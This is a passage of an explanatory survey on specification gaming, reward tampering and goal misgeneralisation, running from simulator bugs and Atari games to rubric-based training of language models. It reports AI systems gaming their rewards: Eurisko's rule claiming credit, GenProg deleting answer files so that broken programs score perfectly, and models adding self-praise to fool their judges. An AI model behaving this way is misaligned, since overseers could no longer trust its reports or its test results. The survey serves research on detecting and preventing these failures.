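In other cases the reward would have been reasonable if the simulated world had behaved like the real one. Krakovna and colleagues show a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The list traces it to *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 YouTube video by Code Bullet. According to the entry, the creature pushed one leg into the other, and a quirk in the physics software Box2D produced "phantom forces" that moved it along. A real robot could not move this way, because solid legs cannot pass into each other, so the word "hooked" is misleading. The designer presumably rewarded distance or speed, which would have been a fair measure of walking if the software had prevented the legs from overlapping.

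Lehman and colleagues describe a similar fault in a simulator that Nick Cheney and colleagues used to evolve soft robots. The simulator calculated movement in small time steps. To save computing power, it used longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. During the longer steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the software detected a collision and pushed them back up. This gave the creatures free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers fixed the problem by raising the minimum size, changing how the time steps were calculated and damping contact with the ground.

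In 1997, Robert Feldt used a simulator to try to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. A good controller had to stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on the pilot, the hook or the cable. Almost immediately, he had controllers with suspiciously near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They braked with forces that would have been dangerous on a real aircraft. The number for the force was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored that as no stress.

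False assumptions can also concern the test itself. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copy their own code, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because he always used the same test inputs, and organisms that stopped copying when they received those inputs survived. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and when he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed those tasks only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the organisms were running.

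Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem behind simulator bugs is a false assumption by the designer, and that designers can make false assumptions about the real world too. For example, someone who builds a system to optimise traffic might assume that the routing software has no security flaws, probably without thinking about it. Krakovna and colleagues expect more such mistakes as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail. A transit planner would have the same problem if a simulator let any number of passengers wait forever on a platform, because a system trained in it could save money by never sending a train.

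### Human feedback and tampering

A reward model trained on human judgements, used in place of a written reward, can also be wrong. It may learn its judges' mistakes, as when judges approved a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, or it may generalise badly to behaviour they never saw. The list has several cases from Atari games. In Private Eye, the reward model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but did not. Krakovna and colleagues note that people can correct such errors with further feedback.

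Reward tampering is different because the system changes the objective or the record of its performance. A system that acts in the real world might influence the reward function, which is stored on a computer, or people's preferences, which are stored in their heads. Krakovna and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of tampering. A traffic system might nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and a very advanced system might take over its computer and set its own reward to a high value. Two entries on the list come close to tampering.

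The older one concerns Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University to discover useful concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that the program kept its knowledge in units with named slots. One slot held the unit's worth and another the name of its creator. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that Lenat once noticed the worth of a new heuristic rising steadily, though it did nothing useful. The heuristic searched for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator.

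Lenat wanted Eurisko's heuristics to produce valuable concepts, but the program apparently rewarded them for the concepts that carried their names. The error was to let a heuristic write in the slot that recorded credit. Krakovna's list describes the heuristic as a "game-playing agent" that collects points by claiming authorship of valuable items, but Johnson describes a single rule inside a larger program and does not connect it with any game. The LessWrong wiki adds that the false credits caused the program to use the heuristic more often, whereas Johnson mentions only its rising worth. He also writes that the heuristic had in effect "learned how to cheat", which makes it sound more cunning than it was. Eurisko varied and combined its rules in a process that he compares to genetic evolution, and this rule happened to raise its own score.

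The other case comes from GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although the researchers could see that the programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the test counted a missing file as a perfect match for that candidate and all the others. The list's shorter version says that GenProg learns to delete the files and output nothing, but omits that one candidate's deletion also raised the other candidates' scores.

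### Clever solutions and gamed objectives

Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing a learning algorithm on Atari games may be pleased when it finds a loophole, because the test is whether it can achieve the objective it was given. For someone who wants the blocks stacked, a loophole is a fault. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

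People don't generally call AlphaGo's Move 37 a hack, because the program's goal, winning, was what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of solutions and the flipped Lego block at the other. They say there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds.

Eurisko's other entry on the list falls somewhere in between. In 1981 Lenat used the program to design a fleet for a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player had a budget of a trillion credits. Most players built about twenty fast, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost fifty ships and destroyed nineteen of its opponent's twenty, which was enough to win. According to the list, Eurisko won by exploiting loopholes in the rules, such as by using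 "stationary and defenseless ships". Johnson describes something closer to the opposite, a fleet that won because armour was cheap and effective under the rules.

Lenat won the tournament, so the fleet did what he wanted. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, since he had corrected some of the program's mistakes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and when Eurisko won again they told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if it entered and won a third time. The fleet could be seen as a clever design or a loophole, depending on whether one takes Lenat's view or the organisers'. A similar doubt applies to the list's simulated footballer, which had to score against a lone goalkeeper. It kicked the ball out of play, and the goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw it back in, which gave the footballer a clear shot.

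The category also overlaps with goal misgeneralisation. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, and their list has at least one case in which the reward was correct. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved simulated agents that were meant to learn during their lifetimes to tell food from poison. The best agents ignored almost everything they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could get every answer right by reversing whatever had happened last time. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but the agents had earned every reward by eating food and avoiding poison. The fault was in the order of presentation, as with the bus company whose connecting train always stopped at platform 2, and the researchers fixed it by randomising the order.

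## What do the catalogued cases of goal misgeneralisation show?

The agents that never learned to tell food from poison are an early case of goal misgeneralisation. Since 2021, researchers have built such cases on purpose, mostly in video games and grid worlds, to find out when correct feedback still produces the wrong goal. They have also noticed a few in systems they built for other reasons.

### Two definitions

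A definition has to separate a system that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that simply stops working.

Langosco and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ, the sequence of states and actions it goes through. Under one explanation, the agent is pursuing some reward function R. Under the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

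p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules

The weights η represent how plausible each reward function or rule is before anyone has seen the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns a low reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) exceeds p_device(τ) on average over its paths.

The calculation worked on a small grid. When the goal moved and the agent still walked to the old spot, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was above 0.999. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was about 0.07. In larger environments the sums soon become too big to compute and sensible weights are hard to choose, so Langosco and colleagues judged their main experiments by watching what the agents did.

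Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. They call a system capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, a system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

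The main difference is that Shah and colleagues' definition requires the system to be capable of the intended goal, while Langosco and colleagues' does not. The bus company's program holds each bus until platform 2 has emptied. If its only camera points at platform 2, tuning cannot make it wait for passengers on platform 5. Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability, but Langosco and colleagues could still count it as goal misgeneralisation, because the program pursues a goal competently and scores badly.

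*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither group formally defines how low the reward has to be. This omission matters little in a game with a score but more for a transit network, where people may disagree about whether the result is bad at all.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates a new level for every attempt so that an agent can't succeed by memorising levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level.

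Agents ignored the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues moved it in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to learn to collect them anywhere. They also made the coin invisible to an agent that had always found it at the end of the level. Its score barely changed, so it had presumably been getting its points by bumping into coins on the way. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent was slightly drawn to the coin, since it missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

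Either "run to the right" or "run to the end wall" would explain this behaviour. The training method used an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's prediction peaked just before it. One training run had therefore produced different proxies for the coin in the actor and critic of the same system.

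Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This makes it slightly less clear that CoinRun, the best-known example, fits Shah and colleagues' definition. The agent can run and jump, but extra training would have to teach it to notice coins before it could learn to collect them, and it is debatable whether that counts as the quick tuning the definition requires.

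In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese that was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A little variety in training helped less than it had in CoinRun. Researchers gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

In another version, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is misgeneralisation only if the designer meant "lines" and not "yellow things". The designer had not chosen between the two, and the reward in training was consistent with both.

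In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices by training 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession, and testing each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object, like a chess rating, predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result.

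The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents that learned to seek one object and then another kept some preference for features of the first, and changing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. An agent's latest reward is therefore not enough to predict where it will go in an unfamiliar maze.

In a game of keys and chests, based on an idea of Matthew Barnett's, an agent learned the wrong goal in a different way. The agent scores only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in the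 top right corner of the screen.

Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up nearly always led to a reward soon after. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour such proxies, which are simpler than the real goal or lead to reward more often. Similarly, a transit-planning system trained on cities that are short of buses might keep buying buses for a city that is short of drivers.

### Monsters, trees and a redundant question

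Shah and colleagues changed the length of the game instead of the position of the reward. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Each shield destroys one monster and is then used up. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters, and the monsters move slightly faster than the agent, so it can't outrun them.

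One group of agents trained on 25-step games, in which a monster was nearly always present and shields were useful. In 200-step test games, the agents often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. The training feedback distinguished apples from shields, since the agents earned points for apples and never for shields. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and having a fixed preference for shields.

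Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games, because they too had experienced the quiet period after the last monster was gone. This is probably the most instructive case for slow tasks. A transit planner trained on five-year simulations would never have seen a city that had finished building its network and had to maintain it.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test. The agent learns continuously and gets a point for each tree it fells on a 10-by-10 grid that holds at most ten. If n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

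r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

With nine trees left, the chance of a new tree appearing at each step is about 0.29, and with one it is about 0.09. With none it is one in a million, so the next tree takes a million steps on average to appear.

At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had learned the goal of chopping as fast as possible, which had fitted all its experience so far, and it felled every tree in most of the 256 copies of the environment. It then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave trees standing. With the minimum chance of regrowth set to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered. Continued training during use can therefore correct a misgeneralised goal, but only if the first mistake is reversible.

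Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require reinforcement learning, or any change to the model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's language model Gopher a prompt with ten worked examples. In each one, a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" According to the prompt, the computer gives the answer when all the values are known, but in every example the computer had asked a question first, and Gopher did the same.

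### Following the wrong guide

In the coloured spheres case, an agent kept following a bot that led it to the wrong spheres. This case is different because nobody designed the failure, according to *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022). It arose in a DeepMind project on cultural transmission, the ability to learn by watching others.

The order of the spheres changes from one episode to the next, and the agent loses points if it has to find the order by trial and error. In training, the expert bot was often there, and the agent did better by following it.

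Some features of the training encouraged the agent to follow its partner, an expert. Part of the agent's network had to predict where the partner was, which made the partner easy to track. The expert also vanished at random moments, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres and continue alone. It learned to do this, usually getting the order right at the first attempt. But the researchers never rewarded it for following, and it earned points only for its own visits to spheres.

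The agent scored far worse than a policy that moved at random when it was paired with the misleading bot, which Shah and colleagues call an "anti-expert". They had hoped the agent would follow the bot to the first wrong sphere, notice the penalty and start exploring. It had all the information it needed to do this.

The likely explanation is that the partner had never been wrong in training. An agent that checked its partner against the penalties would have scored no better than one that followed it without checking, so training did not favour checking.

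The agent would have done less harm if it had simply been incompetent. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually gets a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent that skilfully followed the wrong guide scored well below zero.

This is relevant to tasks where the best available demonstrators are often mistaken. The researchers knew the right order, so they could program the expert bot to follow it and an anti-expert to violate it. A city that trained a system alongside its most successful planners could also teach the system to follow them, but the city would have no equally clear way to test for that habit.

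### Language models that learn the wrong rule from right answers

Recent experiments have reproduced the effect in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained several small models on them with reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A. Every reward was therefore accurate, but a model could earn as much by always choosing A as by solving the problems.

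Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time on new questions with shuffled answers and got 26% right, about what guessing would achieve. The same model got about 67% right when it was trained on shuffled answers. Larger size did not reliably prevent the problem. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut of choosing A, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

Some models still did the maths correctly and then picked A anyway. When a second language model judged Qwen2.5-3B's answers on the shuffled test, about 66% fit this pattern. Under a stricter check, which required the right final number to appear in the reasoning, 19% did. Both results are unusually direct evidence for the condition that Shah and colleagues added, because the model's written reasoning shows that it could solve the problem.

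Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a question with one honest and one harmful option. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer option A rather than the harmful answer. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers almost completely removed this preference for a position in some models, but it persisted in others, especially on questions about other subjects.

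In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built the failure into a small model. They first taught the model to reply as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to A questions. This training selected Alice, including her refusals of B questions. The model's accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

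In a variant with years as labels, training on questions from 2025 left the model performing poorly on questions from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve its performance on 2027. That would be a serious fault in a system that gets its feedback late. But Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect their examples to resemble natural failures closely. The experiment shows that training can make a model better at one set of questions and worse at an identical set, but not how often this happens by accident.

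All these cases involve some difference between training and testing. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong post, reports that such a difference may be unnecessary. Its experiment used context distillation, which trains a model to produce without a prompt what it had produced with one. Although the outcome labels were perfect, the model became more inclined to game its tests, and this could happen even on problems drawn from the training distribution.

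The reasoning behind those outcomes may have mattered. About half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the tests as wrong. So a model can learn something else from the reasoning that led to an outcome, even when the outcome is correctly labelled good.

### Was InstructGPT's answer a case of misgeneralisation?

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. They suspect that few training questions were harmful, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback just as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm".

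Misspecification could instead explain the harmful answer. During training, OpenAI told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred the advice to a refusal. If they did, the training signal itself rewarded the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labels for such questions were noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear.

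The researchers suggest asking how the labellers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If the labellers would have preferred the refusal, the model misgeneralised. Otherwise, it was gaming a faulty specification. The researchers expect this counterfactual test to become harder to apply as systems grow more complicated, because it will be harder both to analyse the actual labels and to work out what people would have said.

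The test is sensible, but it gives no clear answer if the labellers disagreed. The result then depends on which of them saw the question, and both explanations may be partly true. The test would also be hard to apply in transit planning after time has passed. If planners were asked ten years later whether they would have preferred a different design, they would have to say what they would have thought before they saw the empty trains.

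### Varying the training

Training on more varied situations works well as a remedy when the designer knows what to vary. Moving the coin in a few training levels fixed the problem in CoinRun, and training on longer games fixed it in Monster Gridworld. For the agent that followed its guide, the project's developers suggested a wider range of training partners, so that it would learn to follow selectively. But Shah and colleagues admit that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety. Many conditions stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and any of them might change later.

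Other researchers have tried to find the missing variety automatically. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused the training of a maze agent and gave GPT-4 a sample of the agent's runs. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then put the cheese in random places, recorded what the agent did and had GPT-4 choose between pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on those choices and used it to guide the rest of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes.

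The method improved the agent's results in new mazes for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner, because even a good reward model can't distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner if they are always in the same place. The method also relied on GPT-4 having the information that the goal was to reach the cheese.

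Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking always improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. This may be because moving the coin doesn't make a situation unfamiliar to an agent that doesn't register coins.

People may also be able to spot the fault by reading the policy. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy for a small grid world was a readable decision tree. The tree showed that the agent could solve the one layout it had seen but had not learned to look for the goal. This is only one case, and a policy for anything like a transit network would be much harder to read.

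### Training on the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), examines why a little variety is sometimes not enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and a fault that shows up only in rare situations barely lowers that average. They propose minimising the largest regret instead, where a policy's regret in a level is how far its reward falls short of what the best policy for that level would get.

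Suppose that a wrong goal and the right goal call for the same behaviour in 99% of training levels, and that pursuing the wrong one gives a loss of 1 in each of the remaining 1%. A policy that pursues the wrong goal flawlessly then has an average training loss of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, while a policy that pursues the right goal with small errors loses 0.05 in every level. Suppose also that, after training, the two goals call for different behaviour in 90% of levels.

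| | Average loss in training | Largest regret | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal, pursued flawlessly | 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Right goal, pursued clumsily | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The wrong goal looks five times better when judged by its average, but is twenty times worse when judged by its largest regret. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop at a policy with the wrong goal.

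Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the goals, β the share of levels in use that do so, and ε the shortfall that training tolerates, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a level that separates the goals, a policy can be optimal for the wrong goal and lose more than some amount C on the right one. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that training would accept is optimal for the wrong goal in use and loses more than βC on average on the right one. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not how likely training is to find it.

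By contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable always performs within ε of the best possible result in deployment. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels.

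In tests on three small grid worlds, including a version of keys and chests, the share of training levels needed to prevent the wrong goal varied. In two of them, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The regret-based methods store the levels where the agent's regret seems highest and train on them more often. In most cases this increased the small share of useful levels, and the agent learned the right goal where ordinary training had failed. For example, in a maze with cheese usually in the corner, every version of these methods succeeded when 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere.

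The weaker methods did poorly when useful levels were extremely rare, because they seldom found one to amplify. When there were none, a method could succeed only if it could create useful levels by editing others.

The methods also had trouble measuring regret. They estimate the best possible score in a level from the best score ever achieved there. With many keys and few chests, the agent seldom reached a high score by luck, so this estimate was too low, and so was the resulting estimate of regret, which was in fact large. In this setting, the more advanced of the two methods did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true best score, calculated by a program that solved each level, the same method worked in all three grid worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

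Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the system can train in the levels that separate the goals, and that the reward there is correct. Both conditions are easy to arrange for a maze, but for a transit network the designer would need a realistic simulation of the unusual cities, a reliable score for what happened in them, and some idea of how well the best possible network would have done. A program can calculate the best possible result for a mouse looking for cheese, but not for a transit network.

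## Do current language models fail this way on open-ended work?

People ask language models for many things that no program can check, such as medical advice or a plan for bringing buses to a hilly suburb. To train models for such tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another language model judge which criteria an answer meets. In several 2026 experiments, the scores of models trained this way kept rising after their answers had begun to get worse.

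### How a rubric becomes a reward

An expert or a language model writes a rubric for each question and gives every criterion a weight. Criteria with positive weights describe what an answer should contain, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. For each criterion k, the judge reports whether it holds (gₖ = 1) or not (gₖ = 0). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

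R = [Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights] / Σ |wₖ|.

Each answer gets a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when the answer meets the positive criteria and avoids the faults. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, often 16. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the rubric for the hilly suburb has ten criteria, each with a weight of 1, such as giving a cost estimate, comparing two routes and considering passengers in wheelchairs. A long answer meets eight of them and scores 8/10 = 0.8. It also falsely states that the city's present buses can climb the steepest street, but no criterion covers this, so correcting the mistake would not change the score. A shorter answer with no mistakes meets six criteria and scores 0.6. If the model writes both, training favours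 the long answer, including its false statement.

The city could add an eleventh criterion with a weight of −1 for false statements about its buses. The long answer would still win, with a score of 8/11 (about 0.73) against (6 + 1)/11 (about 0.64) for the short one. With a weight of −w, the scores would be 8/(10 + w) and (6 + w)/(10 + w), so the short answer would win only if w were greater than 2. The city would also have to foresee this kind of mistake, and the judge would have to know how steep the street is.

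### When the judge is wrong

A rubric score can rise even when the answers don't improve, either because the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

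A panel of three frontier models graded the answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. In a preliminary test, the weak judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria for medical answers and 76% for science answers. The strong judge had agreed on 92% for both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The weak judge's problem persisted when the researchers trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

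The judges sometimes accepted answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, inferred claims that the answers never made, or gave credit for covering the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes.

The panel also consists of language models, so it may miss some of the same flaws the judges miss. But its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agreed with each other in earlier studies. Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once,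 so some of the details may be due to chance.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward whose bias they knew because they had added it. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature. They tested four features (specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise), each on two sets of tasks, one about health and one about following instructions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases.

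In the health answers, this began at about step 68 for blessings and step 460 for self-praise. The model found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because ordinary training was making that feature more common.

Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Because the researchers planted the biases, the testbed is good evidence of how hacking develops but not of how often real judges have such biases.

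Self-praise also appears when no one has planted a bonus for it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving it high rewards.

### When the rubric leaves something out

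A stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues took the model they had trained on medical questions using the strong judge and compared it with the same model before that training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it compared the same answers without them.

On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. They also became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

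This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. In a sample of 500 questions, such criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something was absent made up 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is fairly easy to list the facts and warnings an answer should include, but much harder to list every way it could mislead, which is the same problem the owner of the Outcome Pump had.

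The 78.4% figure needs some caution because the panel, when judging without a rubric, had instructions to look for exactly the faults that the rubrics neglected. It had to count false claims, rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, and score conciseness as one of five qualities. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they make the figure harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues also point out that their evidence about the rubrics' structure is correlational. They have not yet retrained a model with more penalties to see whether the problem disappears.

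A stronger judge still reduced the loss in quality considerably. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in this last case, the best of the four, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 37.6% of the time when judging without a rubric.

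### Which remedies helped, and by how much

Meta's researchers added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete. They write that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim with examples, not measurements. The remedy also depends on someone noticing the fault first.

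They also trained the judge on human gradings, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In another change, they replaced the fractional score with a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. On their own benchmark, the model trained with this reward met every criterion in 58.1% of cases on average, compared with 53.6% when trained with the fractional score and 51.4% before training.

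This comparison slightly favours the all-or-nothing reward, because the benchmark also scores answers as all or nothing. But the fractional score did better on instructions spread over a long conversation, at 64.4% against 56.4%. An all-or-nothing reward would give the long answer about the hilly suburb a 0, but if the answer met the two remaining criteria, it would get a 1 even though it still contained the false statement.

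Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly ignored some criteria at each training step. They trained Qwen3 models with a cheap judge and checked progress every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost about twenty times as much. In ordinary training on medical questions, the stronger judge's score on a hard version of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. Earlier research found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

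Dropping criteria makes it harder to profit from a single trick. Suppose one answer is ahead of the average because of a single criterion worth 4 points, and another is ahead by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both answers are ahead by 2 points on average. Yang and colleagues give the variance of such a lead as

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where f is the share of criteria dropped and δₖ is how far the answer is ahead on criterion k. With f = 0.5, the first lead has a variance of 0.25 × 16 = 4 and the second a variance of 0.25 × 4 = 1. The standard deviations are therefore 2 and 1, so the reward for the single trick is twice as erratic. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

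Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science test. The largest gain on the medical test was 3 points, for a smaller model. Dropping nearly equivalent criteria as a group worked slightly better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers lowered the medical score to 27.0%.

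Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science test score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training. The peak medical score was almost the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%). Stopping ordinary training at its peak would therefore have produced a better model than the average one late in the dropout run.

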